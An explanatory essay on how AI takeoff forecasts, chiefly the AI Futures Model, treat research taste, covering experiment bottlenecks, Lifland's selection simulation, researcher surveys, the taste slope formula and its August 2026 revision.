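# How AI takeoff forecasts assume that research taste improves

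## Takeoff forecasts and the role of research taste

AI takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to the arrival of AI far more capable than the best humans. Forecasts of its length differ widely, mostly because forecasters disagree about what would limit AI research once AI systems do the work. In several forecasts, a major factor is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. An automated researcher with better taste makes faster progress, and that progress may give its successor better taste. The strength of this second effect is an assumption, and much of the projected speed depends on it.

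### The software feedback loop

*When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), traces the idea of takeoff to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. If each new generation of models is better at research than the last, each round of research goes faster than the one before. According to the *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, November 2026), AI agents at these companies already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they test ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

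Forecasters often study the software part of this loop by itself. Software here means algorithms, training data, training procedures and anything else that improves a model without more or faster chips. A company can adopt a better training method soon after finding it, while new chips need factories and new data centres need power.

There is some evidence that the feedback loop has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, relays its main finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026): Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has held. Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent, because Anthropic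 redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), also disputes how much of the acceleration should be credited to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and when Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's own share of the acceleration drops below half.

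A feedback loop of this kind can still slow down, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more work than the last. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, interpret the empirical evidence as suggesting that the feedback could outweigh these diminishing returns. Others agree that progress would speed up but expect a bottleneck to prevent an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes two possible bottlenecks. New algorithms may become too hard to find, or software gains may depend on physical compute, which nobody can scale up as quickly. Toner and colleagues found no consensus at their workshop, and they doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, because some observers see untapped sources of growth where others see bottlenecks.

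### Why experiments become the bottleneck

Researchers usually have to test a new training method to find out whether it works, and testing takes chips. Tadepalli says that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas are good, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. A company's experiment compute is the part of its computing power that it sets aside for testing ideas, as distinct from the training compute that goes into the models themselves.

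AI automates some parts of this work sooner than others. Toner and colleagues divide the work roughly by job title. Research engineers write the code for experiments, find bugs and keep runs from crashing. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get compute. In early 2026, AI helped most with engineering, especially coding.

If coding became nearly instant, an experiment that used to take two days to write and two days to run would take about two days in total. That would double the speed, but further improvements in coding would add almost nothing because the run would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

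Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had thirty digital copies of every employee, each thinking thirty times as fast as a person, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Their very uncertain guesses were that this 900-fold increase in labour would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. The sample is small and comes from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks it is most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. If so, their emphasis on compute as a limit to progress carries some extra weight.

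The interviewees saw ways to get more out of the same chips. One is to run experiments at a smaller scale, but some methods only work in large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one researcher suggested it might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. Another is to shift effort to work that needs little compute, such as finding better prompts. A third is to choose better experiments, which applies most widely because it helps with both large and small runs. The five disagreed about how much this could help. One argued that good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a researcher who could pick more of them would gain a great deal.

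### What research taste is

Suppose two researchers have the same compute budget, enough for twenty experiments a month. One finds an improvement worth keeping in every tenth experiment, or two a month, while the other finds one in every fifth, or four a month. If the improvements are equally large, the second researcher has twice the taste of the first. The first could match the second only by running forty experiments a month, which would take twice the compute.

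An AI assistant that writes code instantly would not help the first researcher if chips were the limit. The researcher would still run twenty experiments and find two improvements. If writing code was the limit, and the researcher had been running only ten of the twenty experiments that the budget allowed, the assistant would double both the experiments and the improvements. In either case, one experiment in ten would still succeed, because faster coding doesn't change the researcher's taste, which determines how much each experiment yields.

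The hit rate is a simplification, because a failed experiment can still be worth a lot if the researcher works out why it failed and drops a whole line of bad ideas. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a comment in an online discussion of takeoff, therefore treats taste as the skills that determine how much a researcher learns per experiment on average. *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into the number of experiments, the quality of the exploration, and the amount of general insight the researcher draws from each observation. Research taste, as the takeoff forecasts use the term, covers the last two, and the forecasts express it as a single number, the average value gained per experiment.

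That number also depends on the problem. A researcher whose experiments yield useful results less often than last year may have worse taste, or may have run out of easy questions. Telling these apart requires comparing researchers on the same problem, as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does with AI models. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent implements the experiments. Every model and human expert uses the same coding agent. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the GPU hours counts as having twice the expert's taste.

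Jaffe and Sherburn note two limits of this measure. It covers only the experimental side of taste, not the choice of problem, which is given in advance. Also, the chip hours in their tests run one after another on a single chip, so twice the taste means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware. That differs from reaching the same result on half the hardware, because a longer sequence of experiments gives more chances to learn from one before designing the next.

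### The basic quantities and milestones

Forecasters need a way to combine progress from chips with progress from ideas. Software efficiency, written S, is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, relative to a base year. If a new method lets a company train an equally good model with half the compute, S has doubled. Effective compute, written E, is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company with ten times the training compute of the base year and software three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a model built with better software has capabilities the old software could have reached only with proportionally more training compute. Forecasts can therefore use E as a stand-in for a model's capability.

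Experiment throughput, X, is the number of experiments run per unit of time, given the coding labour and experiment compute available. Research effort is X multiplied by research taste, T. In the example above, doubling either X or T doubled the number of improvements.

Research effort raises software efficiency, but by less and less as the easy ideas run out. The diminishing-returns exponent, β, expresses how quickly this happens:

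growth rate of S ∝ (T × X) / S^β

If β were 1, a value used here only for illustration, each doubling of software efficiency would halve the growth that a given research effort produces, so effort would have to double to maintain the same growth rate. Once coding is fast and experiment compute is the limit, X cannot rise much without more chips. With X fixed, taste, T, has to grow at least as fast as S^β or progress slows, which is why taste matters so much in the later stages of a forecast.

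Three milestones mark those stages. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that can replace all of an AI company's human coders. People may still choose the experiments at that point, and much of the pace of research still depends on their judgement. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the research taste of the top human researcher, so no part of AI research needs a person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff speed usually means the time from AC to ASI, or from SAR to ASI.

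*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the most extreme route between them. An automated researcher as good as the best human researchers does AI research until its research taste has doubled, then continues until it has doubled again. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, progress keeps speeding up even without extra chips or faster coding. Forecasters call this a taste-only singularity.

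### What makes taste rise

This leaves open whether an automated researcher's taste improves because each new model is more capable or because the system has seen more experiments.

Under the compute-based rule, taste depends only on effective compute. Any advance that makes the model more capable also improves its judgment of experiments, much as it improves its mathematics or law. The AI Futures Model, the most detailed of the forecasts, uses this rule. Under the experience-based rule, taste is a feel for what tends to work. A researcher builds it up by observing experiments, and it loses value as the field moves on to problems unlike the old ones.

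Two hypothetical cases show how the compute-based and experience-based rules differ. In the first, a company trains a new model with far more compute but no new experimental results. The model's taste should improve under the compute-based rule but change little under the experience-based rule, unless it learns more from the same old records. In the second, the company keeps its current model and lets it follow another year of experiments. Taste should then improve under the experience-based rule, provided that the model can retain what it sees. Toner and colleagues note that the systems of early 2026 did not build up skill over time as people do; they could use only what was in their training data or what somebody supplied for the task at hand. Such clean cases are rare in real AI development, because new models tend to be trained with more compute and on records of more experiments. A history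 of rising taste therefore fits either rule.

The two rules give different forecasts when experiment compute is scarce. Under the compute-based rule, better software raises effective compute, which improves taste and makes every later experiment more valuable. Better taste can therefore compensate for the shortage. Under the experience-based rule, the shortage also slows the growth of taste, because a system that runs fewer experiments has fewer to learn from. Fast progress holds taste back further, because the field moves away sooner from the problems on which the system learned its judgement. Switching a forecast from the first rule to the second, with nothing else changed, could turn an accelerating takeoff into one limited by the supply of chips.

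The switch need not slow the forecast takeoff. An AI system might learn far more from each experiment than a person does, and it could study the results of every team in a company at once. One reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* proposes training AI systems to predict the outcomes of tens of thousands of experiments, which would be very hard to do with a human researcher. If that works well, taste could rise faster than general capability, at least until the systems run out of unstudied results. The effect on a forecast depends on how much taste a system gains per experiment and how quickly that taste becomes outdated.

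## How much better taste is worth per experiment

In takeoff forecasts, taste multiplies research output, so Amdahl's law doesn't limit the gains from better taste as it does the gains from faster coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) gives the example of an AI that chooses experiments far better than people do but doesn't speed up writing or running them. If each of its experiments is worth five times as much, progress is five times as fast.

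A forecast therefore needs a figure for how much more a better researcher gets from each experiment. To estimate this, Eli Lifland first simulated the choice of experiments. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked on the AI 2027 scenario and the AI Futures Model, later asked researchers how far the best people at their companies outperform the rest.

### Picking the best of several candidates

Lifland wrote the simulation in early 2024 and describes it in *Pseudocode for the model*. It starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has a value, the factor by which it would raise algorithmic efficiency, and separate durations for designing, coding, running and analysing it. The program draws these numbers from lognormal distributions, so most experiments are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. Ten research teams represent a whole company, and each can run up to three experiments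 at once.

To pick its next experiment, a team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the largest efficiency gain relative to the serial time it needs. A team with a taste of 1 therefore runs a random experiment, and a team with a taste of 10 runs the best of ten.

How much this helps depends on how unequal the experiments are. Suppose their scores have a log standard deviation of 1, so that an experiment one standard deviation above the median is worth about 2.7 times as much as a median one. The best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a hundred lies 2.51 above it. Their typical values, relative to a single random draw, are:

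best of 10: e^1.54 ≈ 4.7

best of 100: e^2.51 ≈ 12

A tenfold increase in taste, in Lifland's sense, therefore multiplies the value by only about 2.6. A second tenfold increase, to picking the best of a thousand experiments, multiplies it by another 2.1. The returns diminish because the best experiment in a large sample is already far out in the tail, where better ones are rare.

Choosing from a hundred candidates instead of ten would multiply the value by 6.9 if the log standard deviation were 2, but by only 1.6 if it were 0.5. The researchers Forethought interviewed may have disagreed about the value of better selection partly because they assumed different spreads.

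The simulated teams also judge perfectly, because each experiment delivers the gain the team expected, whereas real researchers have to guess. If a team's estimates correlated at only 0.5 with the true scores on the log scale, its favourite of a hundred candidates would typically be worth 3.5 times a random draw. A team with perfect judgement would do better than that choosing from only ten. An AI could therefore improve its choices by judging more accurately or by considering more ideas, which it might generate by reasoning for longer.

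Lifland set the constants so that a typical run without automation looked about right, and he gave every team the same taste. The simulation shows how selection could produce value, but it doesn't establish how much better one real researcher is than another. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in 2025 that the approach had some promise but they hadn't had time to explore it in detail.

### The spread among human researchers

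The AI Futures Model, which they and their colleagues published in December 2025, starts from the researchers instead of a pool of experiments. Taste here means the value a researcher gets per experiment, whereas Lifland's earlier T was the number of candidate experiments. The model treats human taste as lognormally distributed. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. That 3.7 is the top-to-median taste multiplier.

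In a lognormal distribution, every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. If 3.1 of them multiply it by 3.7, the factor for one is the 3.1th root of 3.7:

taste at z standard deviations above the median = 3.7^(z/3.1) ≈ 1.53^z

A researcher one standard deviation above the median gets about 1.5 times the median value per experiment, and someone two standard deviations above gets about 2.3 times. Doubling taste takes about 1.6 standard deviations. According to *q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), Lifland has since raised the multiplier from 3.7 to 4, but this only increases the gain per standard deviation from 1.53 to 1.56.

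A multiplier of 3.7 is large by the standards of the simulation. Suppose a median researcher picks the best of ten candidates, whose values again have a log standard deviation of 1. A top researcher would have to pick the best of about 270 to get 3.7 times as much value by selection alone. It seems more likely that top researchers judge their candidates better, think of better ones, or learn more from the results.

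### What the researchers said

The evidence for a spread of this size consists of opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed some of their friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best person rather than as good as its median person. They had expected an answer of about 4 times, but the median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 for the choice of experiments. If the factors multiply, engineering and everything else account for the remaining factor of 1.9.

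The later AI Futures Model cites answers from twelve people and uses them to check whether taste is lognormally distributed. If it is, the gain per standard deviation should be the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The median ratio of the first gain to the second was 1.01 when the top person was assumed to be the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 when assumed to be the best of 100. Both are close to the 1 that a lognormal distribution implies, though the developers advise taking the result with "a huge grain of salt".

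There are good reasons for that advice. Twelve answers are very few, and the people in the documented survey were friends of the forecasters and may well share their outlook. None of the respondents has seen a company where everyone is as good as its best researcher, so they had no direct experience to draw on. The question also concerned whole companies, while the model's input should be the value one researcher gets from one experiment. A company full of top researchers might do better than their individual taste would suggest, because they would improve one another's ideas, or worse, because they would all want to lead.

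The estimate also depends on the size of the comparison group. The model assumes the top researcher is one in a thousand. If respondents were thinking of the best among a hundred colleagues, that person would be only about 2.5 standard deviations above the median. The same multiplier of 3.7 would then imply a factor of 1.7 per standard deviation instead of 1.5. The difference is small among humans, but it compounds when the forecast extends the curve to AI systems far above them.

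### From individual taste to a company's taste

A company employs many researchers, so the model uses the mean of their taste as the company's taste. When an AI's taste exceeds that of some of the human researchers, the AI replaces them, and the company's taste becomes the mean across the AIs and the remaining humans. The table shows the results for a large company whose human researchers' taste follows the lognormal distribution above.

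| AI's taste relative to human researchers | AI's taste | Researchers replaced | Company's mean taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers | – | 0% | 1.09 |
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 0.66 | 16% | 1.11 |
| At the median | 1.00 | 50% | 1.23 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.53 | 84% | 1.59 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.33 | 98% | 2.34 |
| 3.1 standard deviations above | 3.70 | 99.9% | 3.70 |

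An AI that matches the median researcher replaces half the staff but raises the company's taste by only 12%, because the people it replaces were contributing the least. The next standard deviation of AI taste adds 30%. Once the AI has passed nearly everyone, the whole company relies on its judgement, and each further standard deviation adds the full 53%. Even if AI taste rises at a steady rate, the company's taste will rise slowly at first and then much faster.

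The start may be slower still, because an AI whose taste fell below the level at which companies hire would replace almost nobody. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI companies hire above some cutoff, so the lower half of the distribution may not be lognormal. They infer from salaries that the weakest researchers are closer to the median than the best are.

A more serious problem is that top researchers also set directions for other people, and a mean doesn't account for this. If a company of 1,000 researchers replaced its three best, each with a taste of 3.7, with median researchers, its mean taste would fall by less than 1%. Few people who have worked in a research group would expect so small a loss if the group's leaders left. The developers accept the criticism. They meant to try an alternative to the mean but ran out of time, and they think a faithful version would be complicated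 because each human and each AI would need a separate budget of experiment compute. The model also leaves out any benefit from combining human and AI judgement.

This choice has a large effect on the forecast. With a mean, replacing the whole staff with AIs that match the top human multiplies the company's taste by 3.4, from 1.09 to 3.7. In the 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an ordinary company already gets half of the benefit of its best people, in multiplicative terms, so they reduced the survey's 6.25 to its square root, 2.5. Taking the square root of 3.7 would give 1.9. If the best researchers already guide most of the work, a company has less to gain from giving everyone their taste, and the mean overstates what automation would add.

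A thousand copies of one AI may all miss the same thing, whereas a thousand excellent people can catch one another's mistakes because they have different blind spots. In the 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland made what they call a wild guess that this loss of diversity would multiply the speed of research by between 0.28 and 0.95. At 0.28, it would cancel the 3.4-fold gain and leave research slightly slower than before.

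### Beyond the best humans

The forecasts depend most on taste after AIs have passed every human, when there are no researchers to compare them with. The AI Futures Model includes a milestone called a superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the top human by twice as much as the top human exceeds the median, putting it about 9.3 standard deviations above the median. If every standard deviation still multiplies taste by the same factor, its taste is 3.7³, or about 51, times the median researcher's. At 9 standard deviations the figure is about 45, and with the larger factor of 1.7 per standard deviation it would be about 110.

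In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a billion billion lies 9 standard deviations above the median, so no survey of researchers could test this directly. Lifland's simulation gives some reason for doubt. With a log standard deviation of 1, the best experiment in the pool of 10,000 is typically worth about 47 times a random draw. That is only ten times what a team gets by picking the best of ten, so an AI that got 45 times as much as such a team would have to invent experiments that the pool doesn't contain, or learn much more from each result.

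The developers reply that the model has a ceiling on taste. As an AI approaches the ceiling, each further standard deviation adds less, so the curve falls below a pure exponential. They consider the exponential a good approximation only around the human range.

Whether this answers the objection depends on how high the ceiling on taste is. If the best possible taste were ten times that of the top human, or 37 times the median, no AI could reach 45 times the median. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that AIs at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at choosing experiments. That would put the ceiling at 3,700 times the median or more, which would hardly affect an AI with a taste of 45.

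Their main argument for so much headroom is that human taste shows no sign of levelling off near the top. They also suggest that the best researcher in a much larger human population, perhaps a thousand or a million Earths, might have ten times the taste of today's best. The AI Futures Model's own distribution implies a smaller gap. Going from the best of a thousand researchers to the best of a million adds about 1.7 standard deviations, which doubles taste. Going from the best of a thousand to the best of a billion multiplies it by about 3.4. A tenfold gap would require a distribution with a heavier tail.

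*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues from evolution instead. Evolution has tried only a small part of the space of possible minds, so it would be surprising if human brains had come within a factor of ten of the best possible research taste. At the extreme, an AI might need no new experiments, because it could infer what it needed from those that people had already run. This is a reasonable argument that the ceiling is above the human range, but it doesn't show how far above. The survey answers don't show this either, because they describe researchers who differ by a factor of about four, and that spread would be the same if the ceiling were a hundred times higher.

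The gain per standard deviation might increase above the human range. Human researchers compete for the same ideas, so the easy ones are found quickly. The first AI to surpass them all would find ideas that were easy for it but out of reach for everyone before it. If this effect were strong, the very best humans should also benefit from it, and the gain per standard deviation should grow towards the top of the human range. The twelve answers don't show this pattern, since their ratios of 1.01 and 0.95 are consistent with a constant gain.

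## How the AI Futures Model makes taste grow with effective compute

The lognormal curve converts standard deviations of taste into value per experiment. To forecast takeoff, the AI Futures Model also assumes that AI taste rises by the same number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. The taste slope is the number of standard deviations gained with each such increase.

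### The loop step by step

The company in the model splits its chips in fixed proportions between training new models, running experiments and running AI coders. Its effective compute, E, determines how well its AIs write code and how much research taste they have.

The share of coding tasks that AIs can do follows an S-shaped curve as E grows. AIs and human coders together supply coding labour, which combines with experiment compute to give experiment throughput:

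X = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, L is coding labour raised to the power 0.5, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. Both powers are below 1 because extra chips and extra coders bring diminishing returns. Ten times as many chips would multiply C by about 4.5, and ten times as many coders would multiply L by about 3.2. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Its median value is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, coding labour alone cannot push throughput past a limit set by experiment compute. The developers are very unsure where that limit lies, and their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2 to 201 times.

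Taste has a simpler formula:

z = z₀ + k × log(E / E₀)

T = 1.53^z

Here z is the AI's taste in standard deviations above the median researcher, z₀ is its taste at some reference level of effective compute E₀, and k is the taste slope. Since z rises with the logarithm of E and T rises exponentially with z, T is proportional to a power of E. With Lifland's median parameters in December 2025, the exponent was 0.248, so doubling effective compute multiplied T by 2^0.248, or 1.19, and a tenfold increase multiplied it by 1.77.

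Once AIs have replaced all the human researchers, their taste is the company's taste. Multiplying it by throughput gives research effort, which raises software efficiency:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency. Lifland's median β was 0.315, so after each doubling of S, the next doubling needs 24% more research effort per unit of time to happen as quickly. The increase in S raises E, which raises taste, and the loop begins again.

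If AIs do all the research and effective compute rises tenfold while throughput stays the same, taste becomes 1.77 times as high. If the whole increase came from software, progress also becomes 2.07 times as hard, and software efficiency grows 14% slower than before. If training compute and software each contributed a factor of 3.2, progress becomes only 1.44 times as hard and software efficiency grows 23% faster, because extra training compute improves taste without using up any of the easy ideas.

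### How experience enters the loop

These formulas don't include the number of experiments that an AI has observed. Suppose one company raises its effective compute a hundredfold by training a far larger model with its old methods, while another does so by running thousands of experiments that make its software a hundred times as efficient. The AI Futures Model assigns their AIs the same taste. It would assign no gain in taste to a company that ran thousands of experiments without finding an improvement, even if its researchers had learned a great deal about what doesn't work.

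In the model, more experiments improve taste only through software, by raising S, which in turn raises E. The model also leaves out the possibility that researchers' own taste improves when AI coding tools let them run more experiments and see the results sooner.

Experience also enters the model through training data. Lifland acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. He guesses that modelling data separately would slightly delay full automation of coding, at least where companies can't fully rely on AI-generated data. For taste, the assumption implies that useful records of experiments accumulate in proportion to software efficiency. This was plausible while people did the research, because the experiments that improved the software also produced the records. It becomes doubtful when AIs with excellent taste get large improvements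 from few experiments, because effective compute would then grow much faster than the records.

The slope includes the rest of experience's contribution but doesn't show it separately. The slope is fitted to past models, and the newer ones also learned from records of more experiments.

### Estimating the slope

The developers estimated the slope from how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various metrics. They say this estimate explains most of why their December 2025 forecast has a slower takeoff than the one they published that April.

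A virology test shows how such a calculation works. It compares models with human experts, and a percentile converts into standard deviations if expert scores follow a normal distribution. GPT-4 Turbo did better than 43% of the experts, which puts it 0.18 standard deviations below their median. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them, which puts it 1.55 standard deviations above the median. The gain was 1.7 standard deviations in under two years, or roughly one a year. Dividing that gain by the growth of effective compute over the same period would give the kind of slope the AI Futures Model needs.

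Before August 2026, Lifland's median slope was 2.1. In the median case, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplied taste by 1.77, equivalent to a gain of 1.35 standard deviations. Reading the slope as 2.1 standard deviations per tenfold increase doesn't fit this figure, because a gain of that size multiplies taste by 2.4. If the slope was already 2.1 in December 2025, effective compute had to grow about 36-fold to improve taste by 2.1 standard deviations.

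That is roughly a year of progress at the recent pace. In the model, GPT-5 (August 2025) has 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4 (March 2023), or about 46-fold growth a year. The slope therefore appears to be measured in standard deviations per year of progress at that pace. At 2.1 standard deviations a year, AI taste would take about a year and a half of such progress to rise from the level of the median researcher to that of the best of a thousand.

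### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made a similar estimate for professional skills in general. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes an AI about 1.2 standard deviations better, relative to the people in a given profession. The same increase also makes it possible to run three times as many copies of the AI, each 1.25 times as fast. Greenblatt warns that 1.2 sounds too precise and that his real view is "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

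He starts with exams taken by both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, a US college admission test, 1.2 higher on the law school test, and 1.0 and 1.4 higher on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, a test for graduate school. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. This implies a gain of 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, depending on the exam and the true increase.

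Results from three of OpenAI's reasoning models support a figure of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute. From o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, performance improved by about one standard deviation in both competitive programming and a mathematics competition. OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt finds it plausible that o1 used about ten times the compute of o1-preview.

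Two other comparisons give steeper slopes. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in training compute. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, suggests 2 to 4, though Greenblatt estimated this by eye from a single training run's curve. He thinks the figure might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search ahead while playing.

Lifland's estimate of 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute is close to Greenblatt's 1.2. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Lifland commented on Greenblatt's post before publication, so the estimates may not be fully independent, and because they differ more per year. Greenblatt thinks a year of recent progress multiplies effective compute by about 15, while Lifland's figures imply about 36. An AI's taste therefore improves by 1.4 standard deviations a year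 on Greenblatt's numbers and 2.1 on Lifland's.

Redwood Research's post also raises a doubt about the straight line. In a profession of two million people, an AI that is 2 standard deviations above the median ranks about 45,000th. Gaining another 1.2 standard deviations moves it to about 1,400th, a 33-fold improvement in rank. The same gain moves an AI that starts at 3 standard deviations from about 2,700th to 27th, a hundredfold improvement. Greenblatt considers an alternative in which every tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold. One tenfold increase would then move the AI that started at 2,700th only to 135th.

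He prefers standard deviations overall, because ranks predict too little progress beyond the human range. But he suspects that ranks are more accurate near the top of the human range, since AIs have historically taken longer to pass the best people than a constant gain in standard deviations would predict. If so, AI taste would improve more slowly than the AI Futures Model projects shortly before the Superhuman AI Researcher, and might catch up afterwards.

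### The August 2026 revision

In August 2026, the developers updated the model after learning of an unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. Lifland concluded from the evaluation that AI taste was improving faster than he had assumed, and he raised both his slope and his top-to-median taste multiplier. The evaluation also influenced the first estimates made by Brendan Halstead, another developer. Kokotajlo did not change his slope because it was already higher than theirs.

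| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top-to-median multiplier | Growth of AI taste per year of progress | Years of progress from median to top researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.4-fold | 1.5 |
| Lifland, after | 2.3 | 4 | 2.8-fold | 1.3 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 3.6-fold | 1.2 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 3.8-fold | 1.0 |

The last two columns follow from the slope and the multiplier. A year of progress here means the growth in effective compute that a calendar year has recently brought, so in a fast takeoff it could pass within weeks. Lifland raised the slope by 10% and the logarithm of the gain per standard deviation by 6%, which together make taste grow 16% faster on a log scale.

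According to Halstead, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as expert humans in P-Zero's preliminary results, on tasks with verifiable results. *TasteVal* is probably the published version of this evaluation, since one of its two authors, Dane Sherburn, seems to be the Dane who works at P-Zero.

Parity at one moment shows the level of AI taste, which corresponds to z₀ in the formula, but forecasters need scores for several generations of models to estimate the slope. The level also matters, because an AI that already has good taste when it automates coding needs to improve less before it matches the best researcher.

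The reported level is much higher than the developers had expected. In December 2025, Kokotajlo checked when AI taste would match the median researcher's under his own parameters. The model's estimate was around May 2030, when AIs would be speeding up coding about tenfold, and he thought that sounded right. By August 2026, he estimated that AIs were only doubling the speed of coding, yet P-Zero was already reporting parity with experts. Either AIs are reaching human-level taste much earlier relative to coding than the model predicted, or P-Zero's tasks cover only the parts of taste that are easiest for AIs. Halstead argues that if human-level taste is nearer than the developers had guessed, human-level coding is probably nearer too.

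### Waiting for the training run

The August revision also made takeoff somewhat slower by adding a delay before software gains improve taste. Earlier versions multiplied training compute by the latest software efficiency at every moment, so finding a better training method immediately improved the taste of a company's AI researchers. In reality, the company would first have to train a new model with the method. The revision simulates the training run of the leading AI system, so software gains improve taste only after a company has trained a model that uses them.

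This delay has little effect on a slow takeoff but holds back a very fast one. Suppose a training run takes three months and uses the software available on its first day. If software efficiency doubles every year, the finished model is a quarter of a doubling behind the latest methods, and its taste is 4% lower than it would be with those methods, using Lifland's December 2025 figures. If software efficiency doubles every month, the model is three doublings behind and its taste is 40% lower. If software efficiency doubles every week, its taste is 89% lower. This pattern fits the developers' finding that the delay mainly reduces the chance of very fast takeoffs.

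A company could respond by training for less time. Greenblatt expects this, and thinks that having to fit several generations of models into one year would push companies towards smaller, faster models. Cutting the run from three months to one leaves a third of the training compute, a loss of 1.6 doublings of effective compute, but lets the company use software that is two months newer. If software efficiency doubles every month, the newer software adds two doublings, for a net gain of about 0.4. If it doubles once a year, the newer software adds only a sixth of a doubling, for a net loss of about 1.4.

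Halstead suspects that the model still omits other steps that must happen in sequence, since it left this one out until recently. He therefore adds to his own forecast a 25% chance that such a bottleneck makes takeoff last at least six months. Takeoff here runs from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive work.

### What other skills can show about taste

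When the developers first set the slope, they had to rely on AI progress in other skills, because nobody had tracked AI research taste across generations of models. If taste improves along with general capability, the speed at which AIs passed people at those skills should give a rough idea of how fast they will pass researchers in taste.

But this speed has varied enormously. According to AI Impacts' older survey, *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the human range, and programs for some other games took about four. Effective compute grew more slowly then than it does now, which explains some of the difference but perhaps not all. Even recent language models gained only about one standard deviation a year in virology, half of Lifland's original slope for taste. Greenblatt's comparisons range from 0.3 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold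 increase in compute. An average over such different skills is weak evidence of where taste falls among them.

The skills with good data may also be improving unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress had sped up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them by reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Checking whether an experiment was a good choice often requires running it, and checking a choice of research direction can take months.

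Part of research taste may nevertheless improve as quickly as programming has. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgement about AI safety research, one of its makers distinguishes taste in research whose results are easy to verify from taste in research whose results are hard to verify. Developers can build tests for the easily verified kind at scale and train models to do well on them, so this researcher expects models to improve there by default. P-Zero's tasks are of this kind. Judgements of research proposals are harder to verify. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

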